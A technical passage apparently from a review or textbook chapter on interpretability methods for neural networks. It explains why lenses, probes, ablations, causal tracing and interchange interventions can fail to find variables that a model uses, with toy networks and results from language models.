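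The larger networks had room for separate directions, and a large language model has far more room. The best-documented unusual codes in language models are curves rather than onions. Engels and colleagues found days and months arranged in circles, and showed by intervention that two models used the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In 2025, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text along a curve that bends through several dimensions.

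Codes like these are easier to find than an onion representation, because a probe with access to all the dimensions of a curve can usually pick out each value on it. An analyst who looks for a single direction that rises steadily with the variable will underestimate how well the network represents it. Pushing activations along that direction to change the variable will soon move them off the curve. These cases don't tell us how common nonlinear codes are, since researchers tend to find the ones their tools can detect.

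### The logit lens

A lens needs no labels, which removes one way to fail. The logit lens reads a state h as if the model had to stop at that layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and softmax turns the token scores into probabilities.

The logit lens can find "spider" at an intermediate layer only if that layer represents it in the same form as the last layer does. Layers near the end mostly do, because little processing follows them. Earlier layers often don't, and the top tokens are then fragments unrelated to the text.

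*J-Space* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 (4B), an open model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. A different lens listed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24. This is one prompt on one model, but an analyst who used the logit lens and stopped at layer 25 would have reported a null result for a concept that was readable four layers earlier.

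### The Jacobian lens

The other lens was the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It corrects for the change of form between layers. If we nudge one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ, the numbers in the final layer all shift a little, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over pairs of positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

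J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts and over positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Otherwise, J_ℓ first converts the state into the form that the last layer uses. The average is over many unrelated contexts, so a word scores highly if the state generally makes the model more likely to say it now or later, even if it isn't the next word.

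To compare lenses, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate values that appeared in neither the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens recovered more of these values than the logit lens on all six sets, though only modestly more on two. The tuned lens, which trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output, did worst. It tended to show the eventual answer from early layers onwards and rank the intermediate value lower. An analyst who relied on it might conclude that the intermediate value was absent when the lens's training had only favoured another word.

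The Jacobian lens can also miss concepts, because it has one entry per token in the vocabulary and can only name concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and an analyst has to recognise the fragment. Gurnee and colleagues tried to address this with a variant that learns a vector for a whole word from passages in which that word would come next. It ranked "photosynthesis" near the top on a prompt where the ordinary lens showed only the fragment. When they used the variant to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model's answer about a composer's nationality changed from Russian to German. They could not produce this change with the vectors for the names' first tokens. But the analyst has to choose the words in advance, and the variant sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

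In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens mostly returns noise. The model may not yet have computed anything it could put into words, or the average effect on the final layer may be too crude a guide so far from the end. The researchers leave this open. In one piece of evidence that does not rely on the lens, the model begins to resolve ambiguous inputs at about the depth where the readings become meaningful. Something does change at that depth, but this does not show that the earlier layers are empty. Finding nothing with the lens in those layers is therefore almost no evidence that a mechanism is absent from them.

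Averaging can also hide a variable whose effect depends on context. In STEPWISE, changing V from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x3 is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x3 is 1. The average effect is zero, so a lens built on average effects would give V no weight, even though V is present and half of the network's computation goes through it. This is less of a problem in language models when a variable corresponds to a word that the model would say in some contexts, as most of the concepts that interest us do.

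### A count that appears when a task asks for it

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is especially useful for interpreting a lens that finds nothing, because it used the same model and the same passages for different tasks. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages with line breaks at a regular width and had it do one of three things: continue the passage, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number. They looked for two-digit numbers among the top three tokens in the lens. They also repeated each task after a swap that replaced every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties.

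| Task | Numbers in the lens | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | none | breaks the line at about the right place | no change |
| Say how many characters | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the number | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

These results are for one passage. Over eleven passages the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, and the pattern was the same.

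To break a line at the right place, the model needs the line's length or something equivalent, such as the space remaining. The lens showed no trace of it during that task. But there is good reason to think the information was somewhere in the model, because the model broke its lines correctly and the 2025 study had found a character count in a related model by other methods. So the lens missed the count, and it would be wrong to conclude that the count was absent.

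The null result still supported a narrower claim, that the model was not using a count in the lens's form to decide where to break the line. Editing the number in that form did not change where the line broke. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between automatic processing, which can go on without the verbal form, and tasks that require the model to report a value or do something new with it. The result for grammar was similar. When the model only had to continue a sentence that called for an adjective, it produced one, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When they asked the model what part of speech would come next, words like these appeared at three positions in the same sentence.

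An analyst can therefore get a null result by choosing the wrong task. The analyst can easily check for this by asking the model a question whose answer requires V and looking again. If V then appears, the model can compute it, though it may not have done so in the original task. The researchers also found the opposite problem with passages in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

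### Swaps and ablations through the lens

The swaps in these experiments use the lens to write as well as to read. Each word has a lens vector, which is the direction in the residual stream that the lens associates with it. Take the vectors for two words, such as "spider" and "ant", and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix M. The swap is

c = M⁺h, h′ = h + M(σ(c) − c)

where M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M. The two numbers in c say how much of each word the state contains, and σ exchanges them. The rest of h is unchanged. On a prompt about the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, this changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

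Gurnee and colleagues took 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate concept and swapped that concept for a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to fit the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has the answer. If the swap instead changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

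They also built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied that concept. They split this representation into the part that a few lens vectors can reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance.

| What they exchanged, on 90 prompts | Answers that followed |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 60% |
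| The part that lens vectors can reproduce | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last two rows matter most for null results. The remainder changed the answer in more than a quarter of trials, and most of that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the form the lens reads. So later layers can translate a concept from a form the lens does not read into one it does, and a search at a single layer could miss the concept if that layer comes before the translation. The table also shows that a variable's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance, because the part with the smallest share produced most of the effect.

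Swaps fail often enough that one failure is weak evidence that a mechanism is absent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary of the research, describes exchanging France for China and seeing the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency change to match. It concludes that the four computations read one shared representation. That is a fair reading of the example, but in a wider test across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept had only a weak lens reading before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the number words, either of which would make the swap fail. The model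 may handle small numbers without using this form of representation at all, or it may use it with vectors that don't line up with the number tokens.

Their broader ablations removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position over a range of layers, leaving out any whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Ablating the widest range of layers cut accuracy on the two-step prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a given text, but translation and summarisation fell below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems held up much better when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

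This is strong evidence that these models rely on representations in the form the lens reads when they work through several steps without writing them down. Finding nothing with the lens is therefore more informative for such tasks than for line-breaking. We still don't know how sensitive the lens is to any particular variable, because the ablation removed ten directions at once, regardless of what they represented. The results also come from one company's work on its own models, although the code is public and anyone can try the lens on open models.

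### When two states give the same reading

Masked bits, onions, multi-token words and early layers defeat their measures for different reasons, but one limit covers them all. Suppose that h1 and h2 are different internal states that the network can produce, and that a measure m gives both the same reading:

m(h1) = m(h2), although h1 ≠ h2

Then the reading cannot show that the network fails to separate them. The proof takes two lines:

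1. Anything we conclude from the reading alone depends only on m(h), so it must be the same for h1 and h2, whatever the later layers do.
2. Later layers that give h1 and h2 different outputs are compatible with that reading, and so are later layers that give them the same output.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of this limit as part of a general theory of what evaluators can certify. The limit applies only when the readings are the same. If they differ, the states must differ too, so a probe can show that a distinction is present.

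Almost every practical measure gives the same result for many different states. A linear probe turns 4,096 numbers into one score, and we can move the state in any of 4,095 independent directions without changing that score. A lens that lists the top 25 tokens doesn't distinguish between states that produce the same list. In the early layers, the Jacobian lens also reduces the residual stream to a small number of dimensions before it produces the list, which discards most differences between states.

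Mahran notes the exception, which is when m gives a different reading for every state the network can produce. Equal readings then mean equal states. This is how we know that LIST does not compute V, since 000 and 101 leave it in the same state.

A measure that loses nothing is rarely much use on a language model. Two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same 4,096 numbers, so the measure would detect a difference between nearly every pair of inputs, which would show only that the model had kept some trace of the wording. To learn about V in particular, we have to ignore most differences, and then the limit applies.

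We can still miss less by using several measures. Mahran shows that adding a measure helps a set of them separate more only if it separates some pair that all the others merge. A second linear probe for black and white on the Othello network would have added almost nothing, because it would have merged nearly the same boards as the first. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" was equally simple, but it separated boards that the first had merged.

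## Swapping, restoring and removing internal states

To find out what a network's output depends on, we have to change its internal states and let it finish running. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that how well a concept can be decoded does not show how much altering it changes the output. People also often conclude too much from a successful intervention. If changing a layer makes a model refuse a request, the layer affects refusal on the tested prompts, but it may not be the mechanism of refusal.

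### Readable but unused

Wrong answers show the difference most clearly. The prompts in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for the first key's value. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, a probe of its last layer found the right value 73.9% of the time with 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, and 39.0% of the time with 512. On a harder task, where the prompt gave the same key several values in turn and asked for the first, the figures were 35.4% and 12.4%. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time, so some information survived in every case, but only in the first was it usually enough to identify the value. Patching suggested that the errors arose in the late MLPs, which moved the models away from the right answer, while late attention layers moved them towards it.

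The paper measures how much of the available information reaches the answer as

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; h)

where Y is the model's answer and V the correct one. This makes sense when V is the answer itself, but not when V is an intermediate step. The hidden layer of STEPWISE carries one full bit about V. Its output is V XOR x3, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever V is, so the ratio is 0 even though the network uses V on every input. For an internal variable, we need an intervention.

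In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small recurrent networks to add up masses in five slots and to predict what would come next, which depended on the first slot's total. In one version, a separate output reported the totals but did not feed into the prediction. Connecting the two reduced the number of inputs that the network misread by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The unconnected networks could therefore report the totals without making full use of them in their predictions.

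In 2022, *Much Easier Said Than Done* reported a similar gap for units in four image classifiers. Linear probes picked out highly selective units as the most important, but removing those units reduced accuracy only slightly, and in some cases not at all. The units that probes picked out were only weakly related to the units whose removal reduced accuracy. For groups of units, selectivity combined with average activity was a better guide to the loss of accuracy. The classifiers may still use selective units, because other components can compensate when one is removed.

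### Choosing what to put in a unit's place

Later layers still take input from an ablated unit, so the analyst has to supply a value for it. Common choices are zero, the unit's average over many inputs, random noise, and the unit's value on some other input, which is called resampling. The table shows three of these choices for the V unit in STEPWISE.

| Replacement for V | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero | Right on the four inputs with V = 0, wrong on the other four |
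| Average (0.5) | Outputs 0.5 on every input, which is neither answer |
| Resampled | Right half the time on each input |

All three ablations show that the network depends on this unit. Their results can differ for a unit that carries no information. Suppose we add a unit to STEPWISE that always outputs 10, and make the next step subtract 10. Setting this unit to zero makes every output wrong. Replacing its value with its average or a resampled value changes nothing, because both are also 10. Zero ablation shows only that a later step needs this unit to output 10.

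Resampling avoids this problem because each unit gets a value it could normally have. But resampling can still produce combinations of values that no single input would produce.

Ablation can detect a part that probes miss. Resampling t in MASKED cuts accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, although t alone gives no information about V. But a large fall in accuracy can be misleading, so Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random sets of the same number of components for comparison.

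If accuracy does not fall, the network can do the task on these inputs with this replacement in place. The part may still do something when it is intact, and V may still be present elsewhere in the network.

### Erasing what a probe reads

Ablation removes a part, whatever it carries. To remove one property and leave the rest, an analyst can first fit a linear probe and then subtract the direction that it reads:

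h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Here w is the probe's vector of weights. The analyst often repeats this, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe succeeds. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the model's behaviour changed, and called the combined method amnesic probing.

The method gives the correct answer on LIST WITH COPIES, where a linear probe reads V perfectly but the network never computes it. Erasing the probe's direction prevents any linear probe from reading V perfectly, but doesn't change the network's output on any of the eight inputs. When V is 1, the erasure lowers the detectors for 100 and 010 by 0.2 each and raises the other two by 0.2 each. The output is the sum of the four detectors, so these changes cancel.

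Erasure gives the wrong verdict on MASKED. A probe fitted in the usual way gives every unit a weight of zero, because no single unit is correlated with V. Erasure then subtracts nothing and leaves behaviour unchanged, although the network needs V on every input. Before erasing a property, an analyst should therefore check that the probe could read it, because otherwise the result is uninformative.

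If the probe succeeded before the erasure, unchanged behaviour is evidence that the output does not depend on what lay along the erased directions. As with ablation, though, a redundant copy of that information could mask a real dependence. A change in behaviour is also ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues point out, erasure may damage other concepts, and that damage may have changed the output.

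### Causal tracing

Another approach is to damage the input and then repair one internal state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called this causal tracing and used it to look for where a language model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the analyst saves every internal state.
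2. In the corrupted run, the analyst adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, the analyst repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved state, at one layer and token position, and lets the later layers recompute.

The score for that state is

effect = P_restored(answer) − P_corrupted(answer)

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the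 end of the prompt.

The proportions vary between models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on GPT-J with 501 facts and found a similar overall structure, but also a strong effect from early attention layers at the last subject token, which had not appeared in GPT-2 XL.

We can't tell from a strong effect which variable a state carries. The state above "Needle" presumably still contains the identity of the subject, and restoring it may help just by giving later layers that information. Similarly, if we corrupted the title in the *Cape Fear* question and then restored the state above "Fear", the model might recover the year because we had restored the title, whether or not it ever computes the director.

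A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because its size depends on how we corrupt the input. In MASKED, suppose we replace x1 and x2 with random bits and leave x3 and s alone. Accuracy falls to 50%, and restoring t brings it back to 100%. If we also redraw s, accuracy again falls to 50%, but restoring t no longer raises it, because t is useful only with the s used to compute it. Meng and colleagues report that their results hold under different noise settings.

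Researchers also have to choose how much to restore at once. They often restore several adjacent layers together, which can reveal an effect that no single layer has but locates it less precisely. When tracing finds no effect, the result shows only that restoring this state did not bring the answer back while everything else was still corrupted in this way. The state may still carry part of the information required for the answer.

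### Where facts seem to be and where edits work

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal with ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for that fact at the same layer. If facts are stored where the tracing effect is largest, edits should work best there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and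 adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored over 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among most layers for tracing to predict. If an edit works at nearly every layer, its success at the traced layer is not evidence that the fact is there. The researchers also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation, and it did best when they edited the model to give the right answer to a corrupted prompt, which is the edit most like tracing itself.

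They conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact is during a normal run, while editing shows where a change can override the answer the model would otherwise have given. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe localisation as a standard first step for editing, but warn that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Controlling an answer from some layer is therefore weak evidence that a variable was there beforehand, and a failed edit is also weak evidence that it was not.

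### Interchange interventions

Tracing asks whether a state brings back the original answer. An interchange intervention asks for a particular new answer, which the proposed algorithm predicts. The analyst takes a base input x and a donor input x′, and copies the donor's state at some site Z into the run on x. The same change in the algorithm is to set V to its value on x′. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the two outputs agree:

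IIA = share of pairs (x, x′) for which N[Z ← Z(x′)](x) = A[V ← V(x′)](x)

where N is the network and A is the algorithm. Testing every pair is usually impractical, so, as Méloux and colleagues note, researchers estimate IIA on randomly sampled inputs.

MASKED holds x3, s and t = s XOR V, and outputs the parity of the three. If the base is 000 with s = 0, its V and t are both 0. If the donor is 100 with s = 1, its V is 1 and its t is 1 XOR 1 = 0. Under the algorithm, giving the base the donor's V should change the output from 0 to 1, but copying the donor's t leaves it at 0. If the donor's s had been 0, its t would have been 1, and the swap would have changed the output to 1 as predicted.

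In general, the output after we swap t alone is

x3 XOR s XOR s′ XOR V′

where s′ and V′ are the donor's values. The prediction is x3 XOR V′, so the swap succeeds exactly when s = s′, which is half the time. If we swap s and t together, s′ appears twice and cancels, and the output is always x3 XOR V′. The table compares this with other swaps, for all pairs of inputs and for pairs on which V differs.

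| Swap | IIA, all pairs | IIA, pairs with different V |
|---|---|---|
| STEPWISE, the unit for V | 100% | 100% |
| MASKED, t alone | 50% | 50% |
| MASKED, s and t together | 100% | 100% |
| LIST, all four detectors | 50% | 50% |
| No swap at all | 50% | 0% |

Leaving the network unchanged scores 50% over all pairs, because base and donor have the same V half the time and the output should not change in those cases. A reported IIA therefore needs to be compared with this baseline. The table also shows that an analyst who swaps t alone cannot distinguish MASKED, which uses V, from LIST, where V is absent. That null result supports only the conclusion that t does not represent V by itself.

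In SPREAD, V lies in the sum of a and b, not in either unit alone. If we replace a + b with the donor's value and leave a − b unchanged, the swap always succeeds. Swapping a combination of units like this, instead of whole units, is called subspace patching. In larger networks nobody knows the right combination beforehand, so researchers use distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the combination step by step to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

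Testing combinations of units instead of individual neurons has overturned null results before. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recall a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects stood in the same relation, equal or unequal. The network carried out the obvious symbolic steps exactly, but only in combinations of units, so swapping individual neurons would have missed them.

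### Swaps that succeed through a dormant pathway

A search for whatever makes swaps succeed may find something that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x, output = 2·H2 + H3

The output ignores H1, and H2 is always 0, so the number normally travels through H3. A patch along a direction v of length 1 is

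h′ = h + (v·h_donor − v·h) v

The vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes H1 and H2 and leaves out H3. With a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching along v changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, which is the donor's value, even though the patch didn't change H3. H1 determined the size of the change, and H2, which is normally dormant, carried it to the output.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and give an example from GPT-2, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are probably common in MLP layers. The residual stream is less prone to them, and the team found a direction there that encoded the same information and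 also passed further tests. The illusion could also explain the results on editing, because a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to a patch along one direction. The edit could work by activating a dormant pathway at a layer that does not store the fact.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and dispute the check that Makelov and colleagues used. The check splits a direction into a part that doesn't affect the next layer and a part that does, then patches along the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. But H3 alone fails this check, even though it is the unit that carries the number. Lowering H2 by 1 and raising H3 by 2 leaves the output the same, so H3 points partly in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer. Patching along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

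This objection depends on whether each part is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that the original code did this and that it makes the problem worse. In this example it does the opposite, because patching along the rescaled part gives 2·H2 + H3 its donor value, so the output is 5 and H3 passes. But the dormant direction passes for the same reason, so the check cannot distinguish it from H3 here, with or without rescaling.

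Ablation distinguishes the patch from a swap of H3 alone. Holding H2 at 0 in an ordinary run changes nothing, while holding H3 at 0 makes the output 0. A successful subspace patch is therefore more convincing if ablating the same site in ordinary runs also impairs performance. Checking for unnatural states doesn't distinguish the two interventions, because no ordinary input produces either (3, 2, 1), the state the patch creates, or (1, 0, 5), the state created by swapping H3 alone.

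The two groups also disagree about GPT-2, where the choice of metric matters. Makelov and colleagues measured how far the patch reduced the gap between the scores of the two names. Wu and colleagues used IIA, which was between 0.0% and 4.2% for the MLP layers, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and say their own work routinely gives much higher values, such as about 85% on a reasoning task with another model. Both metrics can describe the same patch correctly. If the right name leads by 3 points before the patch and 0.6 after it, the gap has shrunk by 80%, but the model still gives the same answer, so the swap scores zero on IIA.

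The evidence that GPT-2 contains a clear case is therefore weaker than the three-unit example, whose arithmetic nobody disputes. Barez and colleagues still list unintended pathways among the reasons why steering a model does not by itself explain its behaviour. So one successful swap does not decisively refute a claim that a mechanism is absent. If patching some direction in Llama 3 made it answer 1946 for *Cape Fear*, as though Spielberg had directed it, we would still have to check that the model uses that direction in ordinary runs.

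### Necessity, sufficiency and failed swaps

Barez and colleagues give scores for two questions that these methods answer. Let M be the network's performance on the task and S a set of its components:

necessity(S) = 1 − M(with S ablated) / M(intact)

sufficiency(S) = M(with everything except S ablated) / M(intact)

If M is accuracy, the necessity and sufficiency scores should both be compared with a baseline. On parity, guessing is right half the time, so ablating everything gives a necessity of about 0.5, and even a useless set has a sufficiency of about 0.5. They report that circuits in language models are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

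Ablation and erasure test necessity. Restoring and swapping test a limited form of sufficiency: whether a state is enough to produce an answer while the rest of the network runs as usual. Each kind of test misses some variables that the other would find. Ablating one of two redundant units has no effect, although either unit is sufficient without the other. In MASKED, t is necessary, but swapping it alone has no reliable effect.

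Even a set of components that is both necessary and sufficient for the task may not contain V, as the four detectors in LIST show. These scores identify which components perform the task, but only a swap with a predicted outcome tests whether they use V to do it.

A swap tests V together with a guess about where and how the network stores it. If the swap fails, either part may be wrong. Tsiokos had this problem with networks whose predictions depended on the total in whichever of five slots the task asked about. He fitted a rotation that turned the 16 numbers in the network's hidden state into coordinates tracking the five totals, with three coordinates for each slot. He then replaced the three for the relevant slot with those from an input that differed only in that slot. The swap counted only if the totals he could decode for the other four slots stayed the same. The test failed this requirement,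 so he could not tell which total the swap had changed. He had calibrated the test on networks where the right result was known, and he reports the failure as a limit of the test with that rotation, not as evidence that the totals are absent.

If one alignment fails, the natural response is to try another. Each further failure is stronger evidence that the network lacks the variable, and not just that the first alignment was a poor guess. But trying more alignments also makes a success weaker evidence that the variable is present, because an alignment with no restrictions can make almost any network appear to contain almost any variable.

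## Mechanisms spread over many parts

Swapping one unit can have no effect because several units together carry the variable. People call such a mechanism "distributed", but the word covers four arrangements, each of which needs its own test.

- A *shared code* carries one variable as a pattern over many units.
- *Spare parts* can each do the whole job, so removing one changes little.
- *Divided work* puts the steps of one computation in different layers or at different token positions.
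- *Votes* come from many partial rules. Each rule favours some answers, and the right answer gets the largest total.

### Shared codes and superposition

The parity network SPREAD uses a shared code, in which the sum of two units holds V. In trained networks, the units in such a code usually carry other variables too. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads respond to several kinds of input, as do single neurons in artificial networks and in brains.

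The usual explanation is superposition. As Williams and colleagues describe it, a network represents features along nearly perpendicular directions, so a layer can hold more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a layer has two units and must record three features, A, B and C, each of which is on (1) or off (0). It gives each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

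a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's state is h = A·a + B·b + C·c. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the state and that feature's arrow. For A this gives

h·a = A − B/2 − C/2

| Features that are on | State h | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
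| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we call a feature "on" when its reading exceeds 0.25, we are right about seven of the eight combinations, all except the one where all three features are on and the arrows cancel. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all three are on for about one input in a million.

Testing this layer one unit at a time gives confusing results. The second unit rises for B and falls for C, so its value is 0 both when neither is on and when both are. Setting it to 0 makes B alone look the same as C alone, which damages both variables. A better test is to move the state along the variable's direction. Adding b to the state turns B on and leaves A unchanged.

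Larger layers have room for many more features. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a variance of 1/d. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine typically differs from zero by only 1/64. If 100 other features are on, their combined interference with the reading of one feature is typically about 10/64, or 0.16, while that feature itself contributes 1. If 2,000 others are on, the interference is about 0.7 and the reading is no longer reliable. Superposition therefore works only if few features are on at once.

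### Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition

In a trained network nobody knows the arrows beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns candidates for them, by rebuilding a layer's activations as a weighted sum:

h ≈ β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + β₃v₃ + …

The directions v₁, v₂ and so on form a dictionary, which can have far more entries than the layer has units. Training keeps most of the strengths β at zero on any one input. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters, according to Barez and colleagues.

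Their survey also lists the method's failures. Some dictionary entries never switch on, some duplicate others, and some split one concept into several narrower ones. The dictionary also changes if training starts from a different random seed. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared dictionaries trained with different seeds on one part of Llama 3 8B. Each had about 131,000 entries, and only about 30% of the entries were shared across seeds.

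Another failure, called absorption, can produce a false null result. Let s be the direction for "begins with S", and let w be the rest of what the layer represents about the word "short", so that the state is s + w. A dictionary with entries for s and w needs both to rebuild this state, but a dictionary with entries for s and s + w needs only the entry for s + w. Training favours the second dictionary because it uses fewer active entries. Its entry for "begins with S" then stays off for "short", although the layer still contains s. An analyst who relied on that entry would wrongly report that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

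Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations but not the weights that produce them. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a version in January 2025. It looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one with superposition and one that spread its computation over layers. A successor later that year was easier to train and handled slightly larger networks. We can't infer from such small networks how much the method would miss in a large language model.

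### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known backup components are in GPT-2 small, where they help complete the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of them, called name movers, copy the right name to the output.

They then knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy names, and the team called the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". Four of the eight closely resembled name movers before the knockout. The rest copied both names equally or favoured the subject of the sentence, so only some of the eight fit the description "able to do the whole job" well.

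The team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might favour networks with backup parts. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the test on GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers changed a lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

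A small effect from ablation doesn't always mean that the network has a backup component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single head is removed, using ordinary text. Suppose a head's own output adds 0.5 to the score of the right next token, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up 0.3, which they call self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

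Part of this repair comes from rescaling. Before the output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat that figure as rough.

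Repair can also come from later parts that normally work against the head. If one part adds x to a score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x, together they add 0.3x. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removing the name movers to two heads that oppose them in this way. Neither this kind of repair nor rescaling requires a second copy of the removed part.

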